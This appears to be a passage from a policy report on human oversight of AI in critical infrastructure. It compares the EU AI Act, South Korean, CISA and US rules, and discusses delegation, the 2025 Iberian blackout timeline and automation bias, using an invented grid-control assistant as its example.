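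The invented assistant is probably high-risk. It is meant to relieve an overload before the conductors overheat, which mitigates a risk to property and possibly to people. If it relies on an old reading, it can start a cascade. Its provider would reply that the operator opens the breaker and that the Commission's draft excludes tools that only give her more options. But the consequences of failure also count under the Omnibus definition, and she has at most 15 minutes to catch a failure. TenneT's GridOptions is harder to classify because it works hours ahead and offers several plans, which leaves operators more time to notice an error.

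### Aviation and rail

Annex III covers road traffic but not aviation or railways, where EU product law already regulates the equipment. AI in these sectors is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and if the law requires an outside body to assess that product. Even then, only a few of the AI Act's articles apply directly, not including those on human oversight.

When the Commission writes technical rules under aviation or rail law, it must take into account the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight. The Omnibus extended this obligation to seven more articles of the aviation regulation. It also moved machinery to this sector-based approach, with new safety requirements due to apply by August 2028.

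"Take into account" gives the Commission wide discretion. The obligation also covers only the requirements for the AI system, not the deployer's duty to assign competent overseers. A railway could therefore have software that people can oversee but no AI-specific duty to employ anyone able to oversee it. Existing training rules for drivers, signallers and air traffic controllers probably fill much of that gap, and the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, already sorts AI into levels by how much authority it has.

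### Article 14: five abilities for the overseer

Under Article 14, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The measures should suit the risk, the context and the system's autonomy. The provider can build them into the system, specify measures for the deployer to take, or do both. The system must enable the people who oversee it, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

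1. Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies and unexpected performance. In the invented case, the operator would have to know that the assistant does not check the age of its readings.
2. Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice, or to miss what it misses, without enough checking. The Act stresses this for systems that recommend decisions, as the assistant does.
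3. Interpret the output correctly, using whatever interpretation tools are available. For the operator, that means seeing the predicted load on Line B together with the time of the reading behind it.
4. Decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output. The operator can refuse the recommendation or close the breaker again.
5. Intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure, so that it halts in a safe state. This is easy for an assistant that only gives advice. Software that balances a grid by itself needs a fallback to take over.

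The first and third abilities make the intelligibility test a legal duty, at least towards operators. The fourth and fifth do the same for the override test, and they improve on OECD principle 1.4(b) by making the provider responsible for designing the override mechanism. The second ability is the easiest to satisfy on paper, because a provider could argue that a warning in the manual is enough.

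Article 14 does not require human determination, so an AI system can act without a person approving the action first. A human on the loop can be enough, even where the effects are irreversible. The Act demands prior human confirmation only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd, where at least two people normally have to verify a match before anyone acts on it. The legislators chose not to extend this requirement to infrastructure. If an AI system disconnected a district of 30,000 homes while an operator watched, the owner might comply with Article 14 and still fall short of UNESCO's paragraph 26.

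### Article 26: competent people with authority

A stop button is of little use without a suitable person to press it, so Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. In a control room, authority may be the hardest of these to provide. An operator who has only 15 minutes to act but needs a manager's permission to reject a recommendation arguably lacks that authority.

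The Act does not set a minimum amount of training or limit how many systems one person may oversee, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. Other parts of Article 26 support the overseer indirectly. Deployers must ensure that the input data they control is relevant to the system's purpose, which plausibly covers a line reading from the grid company's own sensors. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before introducing a high-risk system in the workplace.

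For AI below the high-risk threshold, the Act requires little of the operator beyond Article 4, on AI literacy. That article used to require providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that staff knew enough about AI. Since July 2026 they have only had to take measures that "support the development" of such knowledge, without guaranteeing any particular level. The European Union justified the change by citing the burden on companies, especially small ones. A grid company whose outage-warning tool falls outside the high-risk class therefore has a general duty to support training but no duty under the AI Act to give anyone authority over the tool.

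### Later deadlines and missing standards

None of these high-risk duties apply yet. The Omnibus postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. For AI in regulated products, they will now apply from 2 August 2028.

Many systems will be exempt even after that. A high-risk system already on the market or in service when the rules begin to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption covers all units of the same type and model, so a provider could sell one unit of a control-room assistant in November 2027 and go on selling identical units for years without meeting Article 14. It is unclear whether retraining a model on new data counts as a significant design change. For software that learns, the answer may determine how long the exemption lasts.

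This open-ended exemption does not cover systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030. A municipal waterworks may therefore face a deadline that a privately owned one never does, even if both use the same software and a failure would be equally dangerous.

The EU delayed the rules partly because the technical standards were late. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, have been drafting a standard, prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight. Once the EU cites such a standard in its Official Journal, regulators presume that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers. Without such a standard, a provider has to work out for itself what "effectively overseen" means for a 15-minute overload.

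Official guidance is also late. The Act required the Commission to publish its classification guidelines by 2 February 2026, but the Commission released only a draft, in May. EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), a newsletter, reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. The draft came out before the Omnibus became law, so the Commission will have to reconcile the draft's narrow examples with the new definition. It is preparing separate guidelines on complying with the high-risk requirements, including oversight.

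National authorities will enforce the rules for infrastructure AI. The Omnibus gives the Commission's AI Office sole charge of many AI systems whose maker also built the underlying general-purpose model, but not of infrastructure systems. A company that breaches the main high-risk duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower maximums for smaller companies.

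### Three exemptions from public scrutiny

The AI Act exempts the infrastructure systems in Annex III from three duties that would help people outside the control room. The Omnibus left these exemptions in place. It did not amend Article 49 or 86, and the two paragraphs it amended in Article 27 do not concern the exemption.

Article 27 normally requires public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, to assess how a high-risk system could affect fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe who might be harmed, how people will oversee the system and what they will do if something goes wrong. But the article exempts infrastructure AI, and without that exemption it would cover most grid companies and waterworks.

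Under Article 49, providers must register Annex III systems in an EU database, most of which is open to the public, except for infrastructure systems, which go into national registers. But if a provider uses the Article 6(3) filter to declare a listed infrastructure system not high-risk, it must enter that system in the EU database. The public can therefore look up infrastructure systems declared not high-risk more easily than high-risk ones.

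Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system's output has legal or similarly significant effects on them and, in their view, harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article excludes infrastructure systems, so it does not cover a patient whose ventilator lost power after an AI-supported disconnection, even though that patient would otherwise seem to qualify.

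The likely reason for this secrecy is security. A public register could show attackers which software protects a power station or a dam. CISA warns that network diagrams, equipment inventories and safety information remain valuable to attackers for a long time. Explaining why one district lost power might also reveal which line was close to its limit.

Security is a good reason to keep the registers closed to the public, since national authorities can still see what is in them. It does not explain why infrastructure AI is exempt from the fundamental rights impact assessments in Article 27, because deployers send the results to a regulator and do not have to publish them in full. Legislators may have seen infrastructure AI as a risk to safety rather than to rights, and thought the provider's own risk management was enough. But a load-shedding system determines who loses power, and an assessment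 could have examined whether the same poor district always loses it first, or how many of the affected homes contain a ventilator.

The exemption from Article 86 also goes further than security requires. A company could tell a household that its street was one of several that could be disconnected safely, and that an operator had approved the choice, without naming a line or a substation. Under UNESCO's paragraph 38, transparency may have to give way in part to security, but the exemption removes the right to an explanation entirely.

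Deployers must still tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them, though a grid company could argue that load shedding is a decision about a district rather than any person in it. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can also complain to the national authority. On the seven tests, the Act does well on intelligibility for operators but badly for customers. It also does poorly on public oversight, because people can hardly question a system they don't know exists.

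### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It regulates "high-impact" AI, which may significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights in certain fields, including energy supply, drinking water, nuclear facilities and the operation of transport systems. The Act does not use the EU's concept of a safety component, so it could in principle cover a demand forecast that the Commission would exclude from that concept, if the forecast's errors were serious enough.

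A business responsible for such a system must prepare a risk-management plan, protect users, provide for human management and supervision, and keep records of what it has done. It must also plan how to explain the system's results and main criteria, as far as technically possible. The Act itself has nothing like the list of abilities in the EU's Article 14. However, it does not exempt infrastructure from explanation, and its general principles state that affected people should be able to receive a clear account of the main criteria behind a result, where technically and reasonably possible.

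The Act's duties fall on businesses that develop AI or offer products and services based on it, so a grid company that buys an assistant for its own control room might count only as a user. The supplier would then have to make human supervision possible, but the Act would not require the grid company to assign anyone to it. Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act avoids this gap by requiring organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign people to oversee them.

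Enforcement is also milder than in the EU. The Ministry of Science and ICT can investigate and order corrections, and a business that ignores an order faces a fine of up to 30 million won, about $20,000. The ministry has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines. For a large energy company, the order and the publicity around it would matter far more than the fine.

### What CISA advises on language models

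The guidance that CISA and its partners issued in December 2025 is more specific about operational technology than the other documents. The issuing agencies come from seven countries, including Germany and the Netherlands. The guidance has no legal force of its own, so an infrastructure owner can ignore it without penalty unless a contract or a regulator requires compliance.

In the guidance's best-known sentence, CISA and its partners write that large language models (LLMs) and similar AI "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. This is narrower than a ban on language models in infrastructure, because the sentence appears in a table of risks and "safety" means physical safety throughout the guidance. The agencies' reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and that it can hallucinate, producing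 plausible but false information. In the same guidance, they describe LLMs as potentially useful for supporting decisions, automating routine tasks and scheduling maintenance.

An LLM that chose which district to disconnect would clearly be making a safety decision. A recommendation is harder to classify, because the operator would formally make the decision. But the agencies also warn that hallucinations can give operators false information, so the reasoning behind the sentence applies to recommendations too, particularly when the operator has no time to check them. A cautious owner would keep language models out of urgent load shedding and let them summarise maintenance requests.

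The rest of the guidance turns several of the seven tests into engineering and purchasing decisions. Owners should first ask whether an established technology would meet their needs. They should limit how far AI actively controls equipment without a human in the loop, and make sure that every AI-enabled process can revert to conventional automation or manual operation. Contracts should require suppliers to disclose where their products contain AI and to report any sign that the AI can give improper advice. Contracts should also specify when AI features can be disabled and leave the owner in control of disabling them.

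CISA recommends training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as a separate sensor reading or their own senses. In the invented case, that check would expose the outdated figure for Line B. CISA and the other agencies also want owners to agree on roles and responsibilities with the AI manufacturer, the equipment supplier and anyone who integrates the system. This guidance is much closer than Article 14 to what an engineer needs, but no authority checks whether anyone follows it.

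### US federal and state rules

In April 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, published a concept note for a profile that would adapt its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework to critical infrastructure. The profile could make such advice more systematic. The framework, published in 2023, already recommends that organisations define and document their processes for human oversight. It also recommends mechanisms to deactivate an AI system that performs inconsistently with its intended use, in the same words that the OECD uses in its guidance for companies. The profile could specify what this wording means for a pump or a circuit breaker, but the concept note only describes what NIST intends to write.

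Montana's Right to Compute Act (2025) gives NIST's framework some legal weight. The Act mainly restricts the state's power to limit people's use of computing, but one section covers critical infrastructure that an AI system controls wholly or partly. The deployer must develop a reasonable risk-management policy that considers NIST's framework or another recognised standard. A plan prepared under federal requirements satisfies this duty, which arises only after the system is deployed, when the riskiest decisions may already have been made. The Act as passed does not require a way to shut the system down or return control to people, and it probably does not cover an assistant that only gives advice.

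A Californian bill that did not become law, SB 833, would have required state agencies in charge of critical infrastructure to have a person monitor AI systems in real time and approve their proposed actions before execution. This requirement comes closer to UNESCO's principle of human determination than anything in Article 14 of the EU AI Act. It would have been hard to apply to automatic protection that has to work within seconds, and the bill did not cover private utilities.

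State utility commissions, which regulate the prices and service of electricity, gas and water companies, would be the natural place for detailed rules. No commission had specifically addressed operational AI by August 2026, according to a legal briefing published by Mondaq (2026). Only Arizona's had opened a formal examination. It asked utilities how they use AI in forecasting, procurement and planning, and expected to hold a workshop in October. Those questions cover work done well before anyone in a control room has to act. A commission could go further by letting a utility charge customers for its AI system only if oversight of the system is adequate.

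American grid companies must comply with reliability standards from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) enforces. Even unintentional violations can bring substantial penalties. NERC's cybersecurity standards also require access controls and change management for systems that can reach critical grid equipment, which may be hard to reconcile with AI models that suppliers update often. Mondaq treats it as an open question whether a violation caused by an AI-driven decision exposes a company to the same enforcement as one caused by a person. If enforcement were weaker for AI-driven decisions, companies would have a reason to hand decisions to software, which UNESCO's rule on attributable responsibility is meant to prevent.

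Federal AI policy currently focuses on other dangers. President Trump revoked his predecessor's 2023 executive order, which had led agencies to work on safety requirements for AI in critical infrastructure. His own order of June 2026 covers defending infrastructure against AI-enabled threats and sharing cybersecurity information. It does not address who should be able to overrule an infrastructure owner's own AI.

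### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Binding? | Systems covered | Oversight duty | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex III | Yes, from 2 December 2027 | Safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic, water, gas, heating and electricity | Providers enable five abilities; deployers assign competent people with authority | National authorities; fines up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
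| EU aviation and rail law | Yes, once the Commission writes AI requirements into sector rules | AI safety components in regulated products | Commission must take the AI Act's oversight requirements into account | Sector authorities |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Yes, since January 2026 | High-impact AI in fields including energy, drinking water, nuclear facilities and transport | AI businesses provide for human management and supervision | Ministry orders; fines up to 30 million won after a grace period |
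| CISA guidance | No | AI in operational technology | Limit active control without a human in the loop; provide a fallback | None |
| NIST framework and planned profile | No | Any AI; the profile would address critical infrastructure | Document oversight processes; be able to deactivate a system | None |
| Montana's Right to Compute Act | Yes | AI that controls critical infrastructure wholly or partly | Risk-management policy, with no specific oversight duty | No dedicated penalty |
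| California's SB 833 | No, did not become law | AI in critical infrastructure run by state agencies | Real-time monitoring and prior human approval | None |
| NERC reliability standards | Yes | The North American bulk power system, with or without AI | None specific to AI | NERC and FERC; financial penalties |

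## Deciding which decisions AI may take

The EU AI Act requires that people can oversee high-risk AI, but it mostly leaves infrastructure owners to decide what an AI system may do without human approval. Paragraph 36 of UNESCO's Recommendation reserves that choice for humans but does not explain how to make it. Control can also shift without anyone choosing it, as when operators come to accept nearly all of a tool's advice and an update then adds a button that carries it out. Owners can guard against this by making each delegation a formal decision, much as they would for a change to protective equipment settings.

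### Five steps for delegating a decision

1. **Describe the decision.** "Congestion management" is too broad. The description should state what the AI may do, to which equipment and with what data. The invented assistant recommends opening a breaker and also proposes a district to disconnect, which makes two decisions that need separate treatment.
2. **Rate the severity and reversibility of an error.** The rating should reflect the worst plausible error, not the typical one. An operator can close a wrongly opened breaker within minutes, provided no line has dropped out by then. Nobody can reverse the death of a patient whose ventilator stopped.
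3. **Measure the time available.** The owner needs to know how quickly harm develops and how long its own staff take to intervene.
4. **Choose an oversight mode.** The choice follows mostly from the previous two steps.
5. **Record who authorised the delegation and when it lapses.** The record should name a person with the authority to refuse.

If an error would be minor and easy to reverse, a human on the loop is usually enough, though even that may be excessive for something like a building's heating. If an error could be serious and there is time to review each action, a person should approve each one. If an error could be serious and there is no time for review, the choice is hard. The owner must either approve the AI's actions in advance, rely on conventional automation, or leave the task with people even though they are slower.

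Delegations need an end date because the facts behind them change. Providers update models, engineers rebuild substations and managers cut night shifts. For the invented assistant, the record might say that it may recommend switching operations on Lines A and B but may not carry them out, that the head of system operations authorised this, and that the permission lapses after twelve months or at the next model update, whichever comes first. The assistant should then drop to a less autonomous mode until somebody renews the permission, so that an overdue review has consequences for the owner.

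### Whether a person has time to approve

A person can approve an action in time only if

noticing + understanding + deciding + acting < time until harm.

Suppose the operator in the invented case takes 1 minute to notice the alarm, 4 to understand the situation (including checking the live reading for Line B), 2 to decide and 2 to carry out the switching. The total is 9 minutes, and Line A can tolerate 15, so requiring her approval is feasible.

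She has time to approve one action but perhaps not to correct it. If the switching overloads Line B, she has 6 of Line A's original 15 minutes left, and noticing, understanding, deciding and acting again would take another 9.

Suppose a storm causes three such overloads at once. The operator notices all three in the first minute and then handles them in turn, at 8 minutes each. She finishes the first after 9 minutes, the second after 17 and the third after 25, so only the first is in time. Adding a second operator would not solve the problem, because the third case would still finish after 17 minutes. The control room would need three operators, or one who could deal with each case in under 4 minutes 40 seconds. The easiest way to reach that speed is to skip the check on Line B, but without that check her approval is not worth having.

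Delegating a decision to AI can be acceptable on an ordinary afternoon but not in a storm, when several lines are likely to have problems at once. Owners should time their own operators in a simulator, with several simultaneous alarms and slower staff included, rather than rely on an average or the provider's estimate.

For other decisions, it is clear whether an operator has time to approve them. Relays that shed load automatically have to act in under a second, which is too fast for an operator's approval. When a water treatment works adds too much chlorine, it often has hours to respond, because the water passes through tanks and pipes before anyone drinks it. That is ample time for approval, but only if somebody notices the problem. If the AI and the operator both rely on the same faulty chlorine sensor, all of those hours could pass before anyone does.

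### The Iberian blackout, second by second

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. The blackout affected more than 50 million people and lasted up to 16 hours in parts of Spain, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. A panel of 49 experts from grid companies and regulators investigated it. The summary in *28 April 2025 Blackout*, published by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission grid companies, attributes it to a combination of oscillations, weak voltage control and power stations disconnecting. AI did not cause the blackout, but the case is useful here because the investigation produced a rare official record of how fast a large grid can fail.

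The times below come mainly from the panel's slides (ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report*, 2026) and Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:22 | Two bouts of oscillation occur. Control rooms damp them, but their measures also raise voltages |
| 12:32:00 | Voltages begin to climb |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 MW of generation |
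| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, removing 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and automatic load shedding starts |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France fails and the Iberian grid collapses |

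The collapse took 84 seconds from the start of the voltage rise and 27 seconds from the first large disconnection. The hypothetical operator's 9 minutes would have been too long, at more than six times the 84 seconds.

Shunt reactors, large coils that lower the voltage when connected to the grid, could have helped, but at 12:32 only about 58 percent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected. Operators switched the reactors by hand and had disconnected some of them minutes earlier, when the oscillations pulled voltages down. ENTSO-E concludes that manual switching was too slow to connect the rest in time. The problem was also hard to notice because, as pv magazine reports, operators had no live view of the gap between the voltage support the grid needed and what power stations were supplying.

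But people had more time earlier in the day, since voltages had first varied significantly at about 10:30, two hours before the collapse. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) describes a still slower decision, about a generating unit in Andalusia that had become unavailable the previous evening. Another unit replaced it overnight, but in the morning the Spanish grid company assessed the system's security and decided that it did not need a replacement for the rest of the day. The panel's simulations indicate that larger reserves for controlling voltage could have prevented the cascade. Whether or not that unit would have been enough, people decide on reserves hours or months ahead, when they have time to think. Oversight of a fast system depends heavily on such decisions, so an owner who looks only at the final 84 seconds will wrongly conclude that people have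 no useful part in it.

### Scales of automation

Engineers have long needed a more precise vocabulary than "automated" and "manual". The best-known scale is in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000) by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, who studied how people work with machines. It has ten levels:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
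| 1 | Offers no help |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options down to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
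| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

The invented assistant is at level 4, while TenneT's GridOptions, which offers several plans, is at level 3. Level 6 needs particular care because the system acts unless the operator objects. If the assistant worked this way and acted on all three overloads after 14 minutes, the operator would have reviewed only one action by then, and the other two would go ahead without review.

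Parasuraman and his colleagues also distinguished four functions that can each be automated to a different level: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Rating these functions separately explains the failure in the invented case better than any single label does. The operator keeps control over choosing and acting, but software gathers the data almost entirely by itself, and the outdated figure for Line B enters at that stage. An owner who records only that "the operator decides" therefore leaves out the function where the error arose. The researchers advise designers to judge a proposed level first by its effects on people, such as their workload, awareness, complacency and loss of skill, and then by the system's reliability and the consequences of its errors.

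Aviation has a shorter scale, which regulators are turning into detailed specifications. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, distinguishes four levels according to the relationship between the AI and its user:

- Level 0 provides information that plays no part in a decision.
- Level 1 assists people and enhances what they can do.
- Level 2 is "human-AI teaming", which includes systems that EASA describes as taking decisions automatically under human oversight.
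- Level 3 is "advanced automation", in which, according to EASA, the user may be in another place or not present at all.

In November 2025 EASA opened a three-month consultation on its first regulatory proposal on AI, as AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported. The proposal responds to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems by setting out what would make AI trustworthy enough for aviation. It covers Levels 1 and 2. Unmanned Airspace reported that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to build the specifications into the rules for each area of aviation.

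The invented assistant would probably be at Level 1 on EASA's scale. A version that switched lines by itself while the operator watched would be at Level 2. The scale helps a regulator decide how much evidence to ask for, but it does not help an owner decide which level suits a particular decision. EASA also writes in a 2026 paper that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough".

*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, March 2026) proposes four oversight modes for infrastructure and suggests where each belongs. Full automation suits balancing that must happen within milliseconds, provided the system has safety constraints and a fallback. A human on the loop suits predictive maintenance and steady operation. A human in the loop suits high-consequence decisions, including restoring service and reconfiguring a network. The fourth mode, "human-in-command", is for crises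 and large-scale failures. In this mode, people set the goals, safety limits and escalation thresholds, and the AI works only within them.

Switching lines to relieve an overload is a form of reconfiguration, so the two researchers would have the operator approve it. The time condition gives the same answer for one overload but not for three. Their view that a system may need to switch between modes helps in the second case. The delegation record can specify the switch in advance. For example, the assistant might give advice while there is one overload, and if a second occurs, another operator would be brought in or a plan that engineers have already approved would take effect.

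Sharma and Pursiainen's paper is a conceptual argument without experiments, and its criteria contain no thresholds. They list response time as a factor, for example, but do not say how much time is enough. Reserving human-in-command for crises also seems odd, because somebody has to define the "predefined safety constraints" within which a fully automated system runs, and that is strategic human work done outside crises. Sharma and Pursiainen allow several modes to operate at once, so an owner could reasonably keep human-in-command in place alongside all the others.

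### UNESCO's impact assessment applied to the assistant

Before delegating a decision to AI, an owner should know whom an error would hurt. UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023) is a tool for the assessments that paragraphs 50 to 53 of the Recommendation call for. An owner who applied those paragraphs to the invented assistant would consider questions that a purely technical review might miss.

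Paragraph 57 adds that public authorities should first ask whether AI is appropriate at all. Without AI, the grid company could pay power stations to change their output, or have engineers prepare a list of switching actions for common situations. If such a list would relieve most overloads, the company would need a reason to prefer a learned model. For example, the model might find cheaper options in unusual conditions. The assessment should then estimate how often that happens, because the benefit has to justify the added risk.

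The next task is to identify who might suffer. UNESCO emphasises vulnerable people, so the company would start with the 40 homes that have a ventilator or similar equipment. Control room staff cannot see which homes these are, so the company would have to work with hospitals and patients' groups to compile a register. Paragraph 50 also covers labour rights. Operators might reasonably ask whether managers will use records of rejected recommendations against them. An operator who fears this will reject fewer recommendations.

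UNESCO wants assessments to help citizens take part. A company can consult residents in advance about the order in which it would disconnect districts, since there is no time to consult them during a 15-minute overload. That discussion might reveal that the company would always disconnect the same district first because the wiring there makes this convenient.

Before release, the company could run the assistant for several months without showing its recommendations to operators, and compare them with what the operators did. It could also feed the assistant outdated readings in a simulator, which would expose the problem with Line B before it caused any damage. Outside reviewers should then examine the results.

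A plausible outcome is that the assistant may recommend switching if the screen shows the age of every reading, but may not choose which district to disconnect. This is more useful than a verdict on whether the whole system is ethical, because the same software can be acceptable for one decision and unacceptable for another. The assessment can identify the 40 homes, but the person who signs the delegation still has to judge whether 9 minutes against 15 is a large enough margin, because the assessment contains no rule for deciding that.

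### Approval in advance

Some engineers would object that requiring approval for fast decisions makes a grid less safe, and the Iberian blackout supports them. Operators controlled the remaining shunt reactors but could not switch them in time, and the panel recommends that grid companies switch such reactors automatically. A rule that a person must approve every action, like the one in California's failed SB 833, would keep the arrangement that proved too slow.

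The objection shows that a blanket rule would be wrong, but it supports automation, which need not involve AI. A controller that connects a reactor when the voltage passes a set value can follow a fixed rule that engineers can read and test. ENTSO-E says the panel's recommendations rely on solutions that are already technologically deployable. An owner who cites the blackout to justify letting a learned model act alone would still have to explain why a simpler device would not be enough. CISA advises owners to ask that question first.

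People can also stay involved without slowing anything down by approving limits in advance. While no alarm is sounding, engineers decide which actions the system may take, under what conditions and how often, and equipment outside the AI enforces those limits. For the three simultaneous overloads, they might allow the assistant to open any of four named breakers on its own, once each, if readings less than ten seconds old show that every other line will stay within its continuous rating. With a fresh reading for Line B, the system would predict the second overload and block the switching. In this respect, the limit is better than relying on a hurried operator, because the check is made every time.

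Limits set in advance can fail when events differ from those their designers planned for. In Spain and Portugal, automatic load shedding worked as designed but did not stop the collapse, because its designers had prepared mainly for falling frequency and this collapse began with rising voltage. Other automatic settings made matters worse. According to Power Magazine, some generators' protection disconnected them at voltages below the limits in the applicable rules, and some did so without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. The panel also found that some conventional power stations appeared to use the manufacturer's default settings for voltage support. Leaving a default setting in place, even for years, does not amount to approving it in advance if nobody at the company examined it.

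Approval in advance can meet the test of deliberate delegation if a named person with authority sets the limits after assessing the risks, and if the permission expires. A company has a good claim to pass if it reviews its limits every year and after every near miss, but not if it copied them from the supplier's manual.

The test of human determination is harder to meet, because it depends on how much the AI still decides. A conventional relay passes, since it carries out a choice engineers have already made. If an AI system chooses which district to disconnect from a list of 12, a person can examine each one beforehand and remove the district with the hospital. If it may disconnect any three of the 12, there are 220 possible combinations, and it is doubtful that anyone has considered the one it selects. If the only limit is a total number of megawatts, people have determined the size of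 the harm but not who suffers it.

A reasonable standard is that the people who approve a delegation must be able to list every outcome it permits and accept each of them. Fixed relays and short lists can meet this standard, but an AI system with wide discretion cannot, however carefully people authorise it. Even a short list is hardly a "final" determination, since nobody can reconsider it when the moment comes. The hospital's own generator may be out for repair that night, which an operator could learn by telephone but a list approved in March could not reflect. Approval in advance should therefore replace approval at the time only where an operator would have too little time to decide. With one overloaded line and 15 minutes, the operator has enough time and should decide.

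## Whether human supervisors notice AI errors

In the invented case, leaving the decision to the operator protects the grid only if she notices when the assistant is wrong, which is harder than refusing a recommendation she already knows is wrong.

### What it takes to notice an error

The operator needs information that does not come from the assistant, such as the live reading for Line B. If her own screen uses the same delayed data, even a careful check will not reveal the error. She also needs to know the assistant's limits, or she has no reason to single out one outdated figure among dozens. Checking takes time, which is short in a storm. Finally, she needs some reason to doubt this particular recommendation, because few people check thoroughly when nothing seems wrong.

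Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which people collect cues until they have enough evidence to intervene. In their framework, an overseer can miss an error because the cue is unavailable, because she doesn't detect it or because she misinterprets it. In the invented case, the time of the Line B reading might be missing from the screen, and the owner would have to fix the data feed. It might be too small for the operator to notice, and the owner would have to fix the display. Or the operator might see it but wrongly assume that the assistant corrects for delays, and the owner would have to fix the training.

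Signal detection theory also implies that an operator who rejects recommendations on slight evidence of error will catch more errors, but will also reject more good advice and leave lines overloaded for longer.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Someone can notice an error and still fail to prevent the harm. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the idea that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she meets four conditions:

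- Causal power: she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work gives her only a pseudo-option.
- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation to recognise the risk and choose an action that reduces it.
- Self-control: she can decide on an action and follow through. Exhaustion undermines this, and so does a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.
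- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk, and no other interest gets in the way.

The researchers also define moral responsibility by the first three conditions, so an overseer is effective when they are morally responsible and have fitting intentions. An operator who could not have known about the reading on Line B was therefore neither effective nor morally responsible. People seem to feel this themselves. *Don't blame me* (2026) found in an experiment that overseers without a meaningful choice saw a weaker link between their own actions and a drone crash.

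The five abilities in Article 14 of the EU AI Act mostly concern the first two conditions. They do not cover an operator's fatigue at the end of a night shift, or a bonus that depends on relieving congestion cheaply. Sterz and her colleagues also warn of a role conflict when overseers use the system for their own work. The operator in the invented case faces this conflict because she wants the overload gone and the assistant's suggestion would remove it.

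Accountability can improve or weaken oversight. According to Sterz and colleagues, people who expect to explain their decisions may pay closer attention. But if an operator has to file a report whenever she overrides the system, she may accept a doubtful recommendation because she cannot yet say what is wrong with it. A company could avoid this by asking operators for a brief reason whether they accept or override a recommendation.

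The four conditions work well as a checklist for diagnosing why oversight failed. They are less useful for certifying that it will succeed, because they require "sufficient" power and knowledge. Sterz and her colleagues deliberately left open how much is sufficient, because different settings need different amounts.

### Automation bias

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. People are bad at monitoring for rare faults, and staff who seldom do the task themselves may also lose the skill to judge whether it was done correctly.

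*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two kinds of error that automation bias causes. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, as the operator would if she opened the breaker with the live reading for Line B in view. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system did not prompt them. If the assistant overlooks a third line that is heating up, and the operator looks only at the lines it mentions, nobody will deal with that line. CAISO's reviewers run the same risk with outage requests that Genie has not flagged.

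Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 research review found automation bias, or over-reliance on automated advice, in experts as well as novices. It concluded that neither training nor instructions could prevent it. This inattention is a reasonable response to a reliable system, not laziness. If the assistant is right 99.5% of the time, an operator who checks every recommendation will carry out about 200 checks for each error she finds, while her other work waits. When she skips a check and nothing bad happens, she learns to skip the next one, which Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness".

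The danger is greatest when a system that has worked well for months suddenly starts to fail. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* gives the example of software that screens patients for heart conditions and one day begins to miss heart murmurs. A grid model could fail in the same way after a sensor breaks or engineers rebuild a substation. By then, the operators would have learned from months of experience to trust it.

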